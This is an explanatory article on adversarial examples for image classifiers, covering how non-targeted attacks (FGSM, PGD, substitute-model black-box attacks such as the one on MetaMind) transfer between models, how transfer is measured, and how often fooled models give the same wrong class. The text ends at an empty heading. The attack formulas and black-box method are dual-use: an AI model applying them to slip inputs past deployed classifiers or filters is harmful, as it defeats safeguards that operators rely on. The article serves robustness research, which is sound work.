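# Non-targeted transfer of adversarial examples and why fooled models tend to make the same mistake

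## What is non-targeted transfer, and how does it differ from making the same mistake?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change computed to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The same input often causes an error in a second model that wasn't used to create it. This is called non-targeted transfer when the attacker wanted any error rather than a particular one. The second model often gives the same wrong answer as the first, even though the attacker didn't aim for that answer. Researchers have used "transfer" to mean either any error or the same error, which makes their figures hard to compare.

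Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image's pixel values as its input x and gives a score to every class on a fixed list. The list usually holds a thousand kinds of object for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ten digits for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction changes from one class to another. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to lower a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the score for the true class y falls.

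An attacker changes the image and leaves the model's parameters fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. A large enough change would turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the attacker also limits the size of the perturbation, x′ − x, to ε. Under the maximum norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so values of ε under the two norms are not directly comparable. In current practice, for example, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lets each colour value change by at most 16 of its 255 steps.

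### What the attacker optimises

A non-targeted attack alters an image to make a model assign it any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one wrong class, t, that the attacker chooses beforehand.

Non-targeted: maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Targeted: minimise L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The non-targeted objective doesn't specify a wrong class. The source model (the one whose gradients the attacker uses) predicts some wrong class that depends on the image and the model, and the attacker learns which one only after the attack.

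The simplest way to pursue either objective is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted form, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), which subtracts the step to lower the loss on the chosen class t. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. That shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays tiny. On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, one step raised the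 error rate of a one-layer classifier to 99.9%.

In a deep network the loss curves, and the gradient at x is a reliable guide only close to x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore use projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the step with a smaller length α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)) )

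The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step carries it past the limit. It is needed because ten steps of length ε/5, a common setting, could add up to twice the permitted distance.

### The first reports of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described adversarial examples in deep networks and reported that they transfer. In their most telling test, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They then perturbed test images just enough for the first network to misclassify all of them. The second network got 5.9% of these images wrong, against 2.4% for images with random noise of about the same size, a small difference. But when they enlarged the same perturbations to about one and a half times their original size, the second network's error rose to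 43%, while random noise of the new size produced 2.7%. So the direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size, even for a network trained on none of the same images.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed the security consequences of transfer in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, where they attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They could only send it images and read back labels. Starting from 150 digits, they generated more images, collected MetaMind's labels for them, and trained their own substitute network on the labeled images. They then computed one-step adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to MetaMind, whose network misclassified 84.24% of them.

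Non-targeted transfer also occurs between different types of model, though unevenly. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples they made for a logistic regression. Their deep network was much more resistant to examples made for other types of model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%.

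Transfer lets an attacker fool a model without its parameters or gradients, and sometimes without querying it. The attacker can train a substitute on independently collected data and hope that its adversarial examples transfer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that this relies somewhat on luck, and that training the substitute to copy the target's outputs improves the odds. Any error is enough for an attacker who wants to get an image past a filter, which is probably one reason so few experimenters recorded which error occurred. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) gives another reason: chosen classes transfer so rarely on ImageNet that many studies demonstrate their attacks with non-targeted transfer and never examine the resulting classes.

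### Three outcomes on the target model

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, do examine them. Call the source model F₁ and the target model F₂ (the separate model on which the attacker tries the finished example). Let y be the true class and y₁ the wrong class that F₁ gives to the adversarial example x′. The target can then do one of three things:

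- Unfooled: F₂(x′) = y.
- Same mistake: F₂(x′) = y₁.
- Different mistake: F₂(x′) is some class other than y and y₁.

If a perturbed photograph of a cat makes the source model output "dog", the target model can respond in three ways. It is not fooled if it outputs "cat", it makes the same mistake if it outputs "dog", and it makes a different mistake if it outputs "frog".

Before counting, Waseda and colleagues apply a filter. They keep an example only if both models classify the original correctly and the adversarial version fools the source. Both conditions are needed. If the target had already misclassified the original, its error on the altered image would tell us nothing about the perturbation. And if the source had kept its correct answer, there would be no y₁ to compare with. Over the examples that pass the filter, the ratios are:

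Fooled ratio = P(F₂(x′) ≠ y) = same mistake ratio + different mistake ratio

Agreement share = same mistake ratio ÷ fooled ratio

The fooled ratio measures non-targeted transfer. For illustration, suppose 800 examples pass the filter. The target classifies 480 of them correctly, repeats the source's error on 240 and makes a different error on 80. The fooled ratio is 320/800, or 40%, with same mistakes contributing 30 percentage points and different mistakes 10. The agreement share, which is the fraction of the target's errors that match the source's, is 240/320, or 75%.

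Both 30% and 75% could be described as how often the models make the same mistake, but only the 75% describes the kind of error the target makes, regardless of how many it makes. If a more robust target erred on only 80 of the 800 examples and made the same mistake as the source on 60 of them, its same mistake ratio would drop to 7.5%, but its agreement share would still be 75%.

An agreement share also needs to be compared with chance agreement, the share expected if the two models' wrong answers were unrelated. With ten classes, nine are wrong, so two models that spread their errors evenly over them would agree one time in nine, about 11%. Errors are seldom spread evenly, though. In the MetaMind attack, Papernot and colleagues saw the hosted network put most digits into classes 4 and 8 as they raised ε. Two models that each split their errors equally between the same two classes would agree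 on 50% by chance, even if their errors on individual images were unrelated. Chance agreement is the sum of p_c·q_c over the wrong classes, where p_c and q_c are the shares of the two models' errors that fall in class c.

Making the same mistake also differs from targeted transfer, in which both models output the class that the attacker chose. A non-targeted attack has no chosen class, so if two models both mislabel an image as "dog", they have made the same mistake, but the transfer isn't targeted. Papers use the term inconsistently. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, call transfer "targeted" whenever the two models give the same wrong label, chosen or not, whereas *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* uses the word only for the class the attacker aimed at. The difference matters because, as a later section describes, chosen classes transfer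 much less readily.

### How the definition changes the number

There is no settled formula even for plain non-targeted transfer. Extending the invented example back to the original images shows how much the choice matters. The attacker began with 1,000 images, and both models classified 900 of them correctly. The attack fooled the source on 800 of those 900. The target errs on 30 of the 100 where the attack failed, and on 70 of the 100 images that at least one model had misclassified from the start.

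| What counts as transfer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any error by the target, among examples that pass the filter (Waseda and colleagues) | 320 / 800 | 40% |
| Both models right on the original and both wrong afterwards, among all images | 320 / 1,000 | 32% |
| Any error by the target, among all adversarial images (Wang and colleagues) | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| The identical wrong class, among examples that pass the filter | 240 / 800 | 30% |

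The 32% in the table is a joint probability. *TRS* (2021), a paper on making groups of models harder to attack, defines transfer this way, as the chance that both models are right on the original and wrong on the adversarial version. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, objects that this figure depends on the models' accuracy and on how well the attack works against the source, and instead uses the conditional probability, which is the fooled ratio. The objection is sound if the question is about transfer itself. Suppose a weaker attack fools the source on only 400 images, and the target still errs on 40% of them. The conditional figure stays at 40%, but the joint figure halves to 16%. The joint figure may still be more useful to a defender who wants to know how often both models fail together.

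Benchmarks currently use the unfiltered rate, which can be higher than the attack's success rate on the source model. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to make one-step adversarial examples from 1,000 images. The examples fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, an older network of different design, 54.6% of the time. From these two percentages alone, the share of the examples fooling ResNet-50 that also fooled VGG-16 could be anywhere between about 8% and 100%. An iterated version of the attack leaves little doubt about this share, because it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images (and VGG-16 on 36.5%).

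Some differences in how papers measure transfer are harmless once known. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, report the accuracy that the target retains, so a lower number means more transfer. Their 19% for examples made on one network and tried on VGG-16 means that 81% fooled it. They used only images that all their models classified correctly. *Transferability in Machine Learning* counts every image on which the target's prediction changes, whether or not the example fooled the source. However, it tuned most of its attacks until the source misclassified nearly every example, so requiring a fooled source would have excluded few. The "fooling rate" in Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, requires that the example fooled the source but not that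 the target classified the original image correctly, so it can count errors the target already made as successes for the attack.

*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) uses the strictest rule, counting an example as transferable only if both models give it the same label. Under that rule, the 80 different mistakes in the invented example count as failures, along with the 480 correct answers, even though all 80 would satisfy an attacker who only wanted an error.

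Published transfer rates also depend on the choice of images, so agreeing on a formula would not make them all comparable. Katzir and Elovici made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images and tried them on 100 networks that differed from the source only in their random starting parameters. The share of networks that an example fooled had an average standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. Some images yield transferable examples and others do not, so a filter that changes the mix of images can change the rate.

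Agreement figures depend at least as much on which examples are in the denominator. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a deep network's adversarial examples on a one-layer classifier. The classifier gave the same wrong class as the deep network on 54.6% of the examples that had fooled the deep network, and on 84.6% of those that both models got wrong.

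## When an adversarial example fools two models, how often do they give the same wrong answer?

In early counts, two models that both misclassified an adversarial example predicted the same wrong class between 13% and 85% of the time. The highest figure comes from handwritten digits, where there are nine possible wrong classes, and the lowest from ImageNet, where there are 999. Nearly all of these figures are well above what unrelated errors would produce, but how far above depends on how one calculates chance agreement.

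### Counts on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on MNIST for a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and tested them on two simpler models. One was the one-layer softmax classifier from the previous section, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixels. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a class a high score only if the image is close to a learned centre for that class. When the maxout network and the RBF network were both wrong, they chose the same class 54.3% of the time, compared with the 84.6% already given for the maxout network and the softmax classifier.

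Of all the examples that fooled the maxout network, including those that the simpler model classified correctly, the RBF network gave the same wrong answer on only 16.0% and the softmax classifier on 54.6%. Dividing each figure by that model's rate of agreement with the maxout network when both were wrong shows that the examples fooled the RBF network about 29% of the time and the softmax classifier about 65% of the time. The softmax classifier therefore repeated the maxout network's mistakes 3.4 times as often as the RBF network did, mostly because the examples fooled it 2.2 times as often. Its higher rate of agreement accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues also attributed the gap between 16.0% and 54.6% largely to error rates.

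The RBF result is in some ways more surprising. That network assigns low confidence to its wrong answers (1.2% on average, in a separate test on adversarial examples), yet the class it ranked first matched the maxout network's more than half the time and the softmax classifier's 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took these matches as support for their linear explanation of transfer, which a later section examines. Each figure comes from a single pair of models, so the experiment doesn't show how much agreement varies between pairs of the same kind.

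### Counts on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues tested whether fooled models still give the same wrong answer when there are 1,000 classes. They took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly and used one of the networks, VGG-16, to make non-targeted adversarial examples from them. For each pair of networks, they took the images that both got wrong and calculated the share on which both gave the same wrong class. The shares ranged from 12.8% to 40%, and they called this the "same mistake effect".

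Only four of the ten pairs include VGG-16, the source model. The other six compare two target models with each other. For the four pairs with the source, the published percentages imply these counts:

| Target model | Images it misclassified | Same wrong class as VGG-16 | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 16 | 17% |
| ResNet-101 | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| ResNet-152 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
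| ResNet-50 | 83 | 19 | 23% |

With so few images, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about 11% to 26% for GoogLeNet and from 15% to 33% for ResNet-50. The overall level is better supported, because Liu and colleagues repeated the count with two one-step attacks and again found shares between 15% and 23% for the pairs that include VGG-16. The share could differ for smaller perturbations, though, because all of these were large. The typical (root mean square) change to a colour value was about 23 of its 255 steps, whereas current benchmarks allow no value to change by more than 16.

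The 40% figure is for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two target models of the same design. They gave the same wrong class on about 30 images, but ResNet-101 matched the source model, VGG-16, on only 15. So on a dozen or more images, the two ResNets agreed on a wrong class that VGG-16 had not predicted. An adversarial example can evidently lead two similar networks to the same error even when the source model makes a different one.

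### How much agreement would chance produce?

The uniform baseline assumes that both models spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes, so with K classes they agree 1 / (K − 1) of the time. This gives the 11% already mentioned for ten digits, but only 0.1% for ImageNet. With two classes it is 100%, because there is only one wrong class. Liu and colleagues were using this baseline when they called their percentages surprisingly high given 999 possible wrong classes.

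The fairer, frequency-based baseline is the sum from the previous section, Σ p_c · q_c, which uses the actual shares of the two models' errors in each wrong class c. This sum grows quickly when both models favour the same class. Suppose each model puts a certain share of its errors in one common class and spreads the rest evenly:

| Share of each model's errors in the common class | Chance agreement with 10 classes | Chance agreement with 1,000 classes |
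|---|---|---|
| No favoured class | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 28.1% | 25.0% |

If two models put the same share of their errors in the same one of 1,000 classes, their chance agreement is close to the square of that share, because the other classes add very little. At a share of 50%, two models with unrelated errors would agree about 25% of the time, which is higher than any figure in the VGG-16 table. This requires both models to favour the same class. If one model puts half its errors in "jigsaw puzzle" and the other puts half in "prayer rug", chance agreement stays below 0.1%.

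Liu and colleagues list the five most common wrong labels for each network, which is enough to check their own result. VGG-16 labelled 15% of the adversarial images "jigsaw puzzle", 7% "African chameleon" and 5% "prayer rug". GoogLeNet gave the same three labels to 7%, 4% and 12%. These labels alone contribute

0.15 × 0.07 + 0.07 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.12 ≈ 0.019

or about 2%, some twenty times the uniform baseline. The labels outside the lists would add something, but none of them can exceed 3% for either network, and this caps the total at about 4.5%. Unrelated errors would then produce at most four or so matches among GoogLeNet's 95 errors, and Liu and colleagues found 16. For ResNet-50 the same calculation gives between 2% and 4%, against an observed 23%. So the same mistake effect is real in these data, but it is several times chance, not the 170 times or more that the uniform baseline would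 suggest.

The digit counts are harder to check, because Goodfellow and colleagues don't report how often each wrong class occurred among the adversarial examples. They do report it for random noise images, where a maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. Two models with that distribution would agree at least 24% of the time by chance. To reach 84.6% by chance, two models with identical frequencies would need to put about 92% of their errors in a single digit, which is hard to believe across a test set of all ten digits. The RBF network's 54.3% could more easily be due to chance, because unrelated errors would produce about the same figure if both models put roughly two-thirds of their errors in one digit and the rest in another.

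### Dominant labels

Wrong answers are most concentrated on a few labels with universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a pattern changing each colour value by at most 10 steps changed GoogLeNet's label on 78.9% of ImageNet validation images. They then drew a graph with an arrow from class i to class j wherever the majority of images of class i were labelled j after the perturbation. The graph had separate clusters, and in each one most arrows pointed to a single label, which they called a "dominant label". Their algorithm doesn't target any particular label, and they suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

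*FG-UAP* (2022) measured the same tendency for a later kind of universal perturbation, using the percentage of predictions that fell in the few most frequent classes. This percentage was extremely high for every network tested, whereas any one class would normally receive about 0.1% of predictions. Each network's most frequent class was also the class it predicted when given the perturbation alone.

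Universal perturbations transfer as well. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on at least 53% of images. But they counted only changed labels and didn't compare the new labels between networks. Two networks could agree on most of their errors, whatever the image shows, if they share a dominant label, and would almost never agree if their dominant labels differ. The share of errors on which they agree would therefore mean very little without the frequency-based baseline for comparison.

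### Errors that depend on the true class

Even the frequency-based baseline can be too low, because the wrong class a model predicts depends on the true class. Among examples that transferred between ImageNet networks, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* found that about 85% of those made from images of dogs and other canines were classified as another canine, and 71% of those made from birds as another bird. Ordinary errors are similarly concentrated. In fine-grained image classification, *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that the 100 most common pairs of true and predicted class covered 45.5% of a model's mistakes on new images.

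Suppose there are ten classes, each with a different lookalike. On each class, both models give the lookalike as the answer in half of their errors and spread the other half evenly over the remaining eight classes. Every class is then equally common as a wrong answer overall, so the chance agreement calculated from these overall frequencies is only 10%. Yet the models would agree on 28% of their joint errors, even if each model's wrong answers depended on nothing about the image except its true class.

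One could also calculate a separate baseline for every input. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this for multiple-choice science questions, where many models choose certain wrong options. For each question, it estimates how often models outside the pair choose the same wrong answer, then tests whether the pair agrees more often than that.

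The right baseline depends on what one wants to explain. If two networks both mistake one breed of terrier for another because the breeds look alike, a separate baseline for each true class would count that agreement as chance, although the resemblance may be a large part of why fooled models agree. The overall frequencies are better for deciding whether there is anything to explain. A baseline for each class or input is useful afterwards, for measuring how much of the agreement is specific to a pair of models. Neither Goodfellow and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues break down the wrong answers by true class, so nobody can apply a per-class baseline to their published figures.

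### Do models also agree on ordinary errors?

Models tend to fail on the same unaltered inputs, but this doesn't mean they give the same wrong answer. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) summarises the result, saying that two models were both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For two models with 75% accuracy, independent errors would give 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so the observed figure would be about 87.5%. Each model would then share three-quarters of its errors with the other, compared with one quarter if errors were independent.

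Researchers often express this overlap as error consistency:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap here means the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and the example above scores 0.67. This measure ignores whether the wrong answers match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models that are always wrong get a perfect score of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer. Similarly, *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every model misclassified, compared with the zero to three expected by chance, but the models may have given different wrong diagnoses.

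Joint failure settles the matter only when there are two possible answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied language models judging whether claims were true or false, and split the probability that both are wrong into two terms:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance. The rest comes from correlation, which accounted for about half of the joint errors in the study's data. With more than two classes, the probability that both models make the same mistake is the whole expression multiplied by the share of joint errors in which they give the same wrong answer.

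The largest counts of matching wrong answers come from language models on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options uniformly at random. On Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. Models with the same architecture agreed more, which fits the higher figures for pairs of ResNets in Liu and colleagues' test. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for shared developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure.

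Both of these papers use the uniform baseline. Goel and colleagues justify it by noting that the options of a multiple-choice question can appear in any order, so "option B" is not a class in the way that "jigsaw puzzle" is. Models may still favour a position in the list, so Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, preserved each model's frequencies of wrong answers when calculating chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed (67%), against an expected 31%. The sample is tiny, and in the same check the largest of three Claude models did not agree with GPT-4.1 more than chance would predict.

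For comparison, the table below gives the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest excess possible, (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), using the uniform baseline throughout:

| Errors compared | Agreement share | Uniform chance | Fraction of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial digits, maxout and softmax (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 84.6% | 11.1% | 83% |
| Adversarial digits, maxout and RBF (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 54.3% | 11.1% | 49% |
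| Adversarial ImageNet images, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (Liu and colleagues) | 16.8% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Ordinary questions, HELM (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33.3% | 40% |
| Ordinary questions, Hugging Face (Kim and colleagues) | 42.3% | 12.7% | 34% |

Models clearly agree on wrong answers for ordinary inputs too. But the rows differ in task and type of model, so they can't show whether an attack makes two given models agree more than they otherwise would. Errors in the answer key can also make models appear to agree on a mistake when both are right. This is much less likely in the adversarial counts, because Liu and colleagues began with images that all their networks had classified in accordance with the key.

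Evidence from image classifiers would be a closer comparison, but there is less of it. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how many models from other families shared each wrong answer that a model gave on 500 unaltered images. In one of its two test domains, it found 16,416 cases where at least three-quarters of the other models shared the wrong answer, and 79,704 where at most a quarter did. Models that answered correctly were counted as not sharing the error, so these numbers understate the agreement among models that were wrong. After a perturbation, models kept widely shared wrong answers 61% of the time and those that few others shared 27% of the time.

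Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, come closer to the measure needed here. They take only the images that two observers both get wrong and correct their agreement for how often each wrong answer was given. On photographs with moderate distortions, such as blurring or reduced contrast, several models matched people's wrong answers nearly as well as people matched each other's. People agreed with each other least when the distortion was so severe that they could only guess, so making an image harder doesn't in itself lead observers to the same wrong answer.

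### Missing counts for newer networks

The five networks that Liu and colleagues compared date from 2014 and 2015, and the large recent comparisons don't report how often newer networks give the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred attacks on eight networks, including four vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), but they recorded only whether each prediction was wrong. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* examined the wrong classes chosen by seven networks, including two vision transformers. It compared them with the true class and with the network's ranking of classes on the unaltered image, but not with the class another network chose.

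Newer and more accurate image classifiers may agree more often, as the trend in language models suggests, but adversarial examples may behave differently, and transformers differ more from VGG-16 than the ResNets do. Agreement used to be hard to measure partly because there were few joint errors to count. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a basic iterated attack on ResNet-50 fooled a standard vision transformer on only 7.5% of 1,000 images. One of the stronger attacks raised this to 46.3%, or more than 450 images, several times as many joint errors as Liu and colleagues had for any pair. Anyone who reruns such an attack and saves the predicted labels could use them to calculate the agreement share and both baselines.

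## What does the correlation between transfer and same mistakes show?

The target models that an attack fools most often also repeat the source model's mistake most often. Waseda and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the fooled ratio and the same mistake ratio, and concluded that transfer and same mistakes are strongly associated. They probably are, but this correlation is poor evidence for it, and the agreement share is much better evidence. Every same mistake also counts towards the fooled ratio, so the two ratios would rise together even if models agreed no more often than chance.

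### The experiment

Waseda and colleagues used three image datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels) and STL-10 (similar photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, with only 5,000 for training). They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and larger convolutional networks from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families on the photographs.

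They tested each source model's adversarial examples on targets ranging from networks with a different architecture to near-copies of the source. Some near-copies shared the source's architecture, and some of these also started training from the same initial weights. Others were the source itself earlier in training, for example after 80 of its 100 passes through the training images.

They attacked 2,000 test images with a one-step attack and with ten-step PGD, each in a non-targeted and a targeted version. Their one-step attack moves along the gradient itself rather than its sign:

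x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

The Euclidean size of the perturbations was limited to ε = 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ε = 5.0 for STL-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a colour value typically changes by about 5 of its 255 steps on CIFAR-10 and 8 on STL-10, much less than the 23 steps in Liu and colleagues' test.

When a non-targeted example fooled the target model, the target usually gave the same wrong class as the source. In a smaller but substantial share of cases it gave a different wrong class, even when the two models were near-copies. A third attack, which adds momentum to the repeated steps, produced the same pattern.

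Two other attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the source model, produced too few errors to analyse. Their examples hardly transferred, even to the source model's own checkpoint from 20 training passes earlier. The results therefore apply only to perturbations that go well past the source model's decision boundary.

### Correlating a part with the whole

The argument in this part is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions. Write F for the fooled ratio, S for the same mistake ratio and D for the different mistake ratio, each measured once per target model. Then F = S + D. If σ_S and σ_D are the standard deviations of S and D across target models, and c is their covariance, the variance of F is σ_S² + σ_D² + 2c and its covariance with S is σ_S² + c. So

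corr(F, S) = (σ_S² + c) / (σ_S · √(σ_S² + σ_D² + 2c))

Suppose that S and D are uncorrelated, so that c = 0. With k = σ_D / σ_S, the formula reduces to

corr(F, S) = 1 / √(1 + k²)

If the same mistake ratio and the different mistake ratio are uncorrelated and vary equally across the targets, the correlation between the transfer rate and the same mistake ratio is 0.71. It exceeds 0.99 once the standard deviation of the different mistake ratio falls below about 0.14 times that of the same mistake ratio. For instance, if the same mistake ratio has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that of the different mistake ratio must be less than about 3 points.

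If S and D are themselves correlated, with coefficient ρ, the general result is

1 − corr(F, S)² = k²(1 − ρ²) / (1 + k² + 2ρk)

The right-hand side is small when k is small or when ρ is close to 1. With ρ = 0.9, for example, the correlation between F and S exceeds 0.99 for any k up to 0.46. When ρ = 1, S and D rise in exact proportion, and the correlation between F and S is 1 however much D varies.

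Pure chance is one example of that extreme case. With ten classes and the uniform baseline, S is always F/9. The table compares this pattern with two other invented ones for four target models. Each cell gives the same mistake ratio, with the agreement share in brackets.

| Fooled ratio | Agreement at chance (1/9) | Different mistakes fixed at 10 points | Agreement falling as transfer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
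| 20% | 2.2% (11%) | 10% (50%) | 16% (80%) |
| 40% | 4.4% (11%) | 30% (75%) | 22% (55%) |
| 60% | 6.7% (11%) | 50% (83%) | 28% (47%) |
| 80% | 8.9% (11%) | 70% (88%) | 34% (43%) |
| Correlation of F and S | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three correlations are exactly 1, because the points for each pattern lie on a rising straight line. The lines differ in slope, but this doesn't affect the correlation. For every 100 more examples that fool the target, there are 11 more same mistakes in the first pattern, 100 in the second and 30 in the third. The slope would therefore be a much more informative measure of how transfer and same mistakes are related.

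Real counts include sampling noise, which lowers the correlation slightly. If all 2,000 images passed the filter and models agreed only by chance, the four fooled ratios in the table would give a correlation of about 0.98. A correlation above 0.99 is therefore weak evidence against pure chance, and comparing the agreement share directly with 11% gives much stronger evidence.

A high correlation isn't guaranteed, however. For the four target models in Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test, the counts in the previous section give a correlation of only 0.08 between joint errors and same mistakes, but 0.97 between joint errors and different mistakes. GoogLeNet made the most errors but fewer same mistakes than ResNet-50. Four targets are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the number of same mistakes varied only between 15 and 19. Still, the example shows that when most joint errors are different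 mistakes, the total number of joint errors follows the number of different mistakes.

The correlation of 0.99 means that in Waseda and colleagues' data, different mistakes either varied very little across target models or varied in step with same mistakes. The first seems more likely, because different mistakes persisted even between near-copies. If the different mistake ratio stays nearly constant, the agreement share must rise with the fooled ratio, as in the middle column of the table.

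Correlating same mistakes with different mistakes would avoid counting any case twice. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* defines "untargeted" transfer as a different mistake, meaning an error in some class other than the one the source model gave. But this correlation is also biased, because S and D cannot add up to more than 100%. When an attack fools the target nearly every time, a higher S means a lower D. Plotting the agreement share against the fooled ratio is simpler, since chance alone would give a flat line.

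### Agreement compared with chance

When both models were wrong in the non-targeted tests, they made the same mistake more than half the time, compared with 11% if they had picked wrong labels uniformly at random. This is better evidence than the correlation that fooled models tend to make the same mistake, although chance agreement can exceed 11% when models favour certain labels or some classes look alike.

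Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem, because the attacker decides which wrong classes the source model gives. If the attacker chooses each of the nine wrong classes equally often and the source model outputs them, an unrelated target model would match the source one time in nine, regardless of which labels it outputs most often or which classes look alike.

In a separate test, Waseda and colleagues used a ten-step targeted attack to make adversarial examples from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ResNet-18 as the source model and VGG-16 as the target model. The examples fooled ResNet-18 on 4,586 images. VGG-16 also misclassified 676 of those, and it gave the same wrong class as ResNet-18 on 426. The two models therefore made the same mistake on 63% of the images that fooled both, nearly six times the rate expected by chance.

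They also tested photographs of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. For targeted examples made on ResNet-18, the agreement share with VGG-16 was 9.4% for the one-step attack and 6.0% for the ten-step attack, compared with 1% by chance. Non-targeted examples produced more same mistakes, but chance agreement is harder to estimate for them because the aircraft look similar.

The CIFAR-10 test also included a second version of the attack, which used DenseNet-121 alongside ResNet-18 to compute the perturbation. It gives a rare comparison in which transfer increases while the two models stay the same:

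| Networks used to make the example | Fooled ResNet-18 | Also fooled VGG-16 | Same mistakes | Different mistakes | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 676 | 426 | 250 | 63% |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 1,058 | 842 | 216 | 80% |

The fooled ratio rose from 15% to 35%, and the agreement share rose with it. Greater similarity between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 can't be the reason, because neither network changed. The agreement share rose because same mistakes grew faster than different mistakes, which also rose, from 5.5% to 7.2% of the examples that fooled ResNet-18, although Waseda and colleagues point out that their number fell by 34. The comparison is imperfect because the second attack fooled ResNet-18 on far fewer images, and networks may agree more readily on those images.

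### Boundary distance

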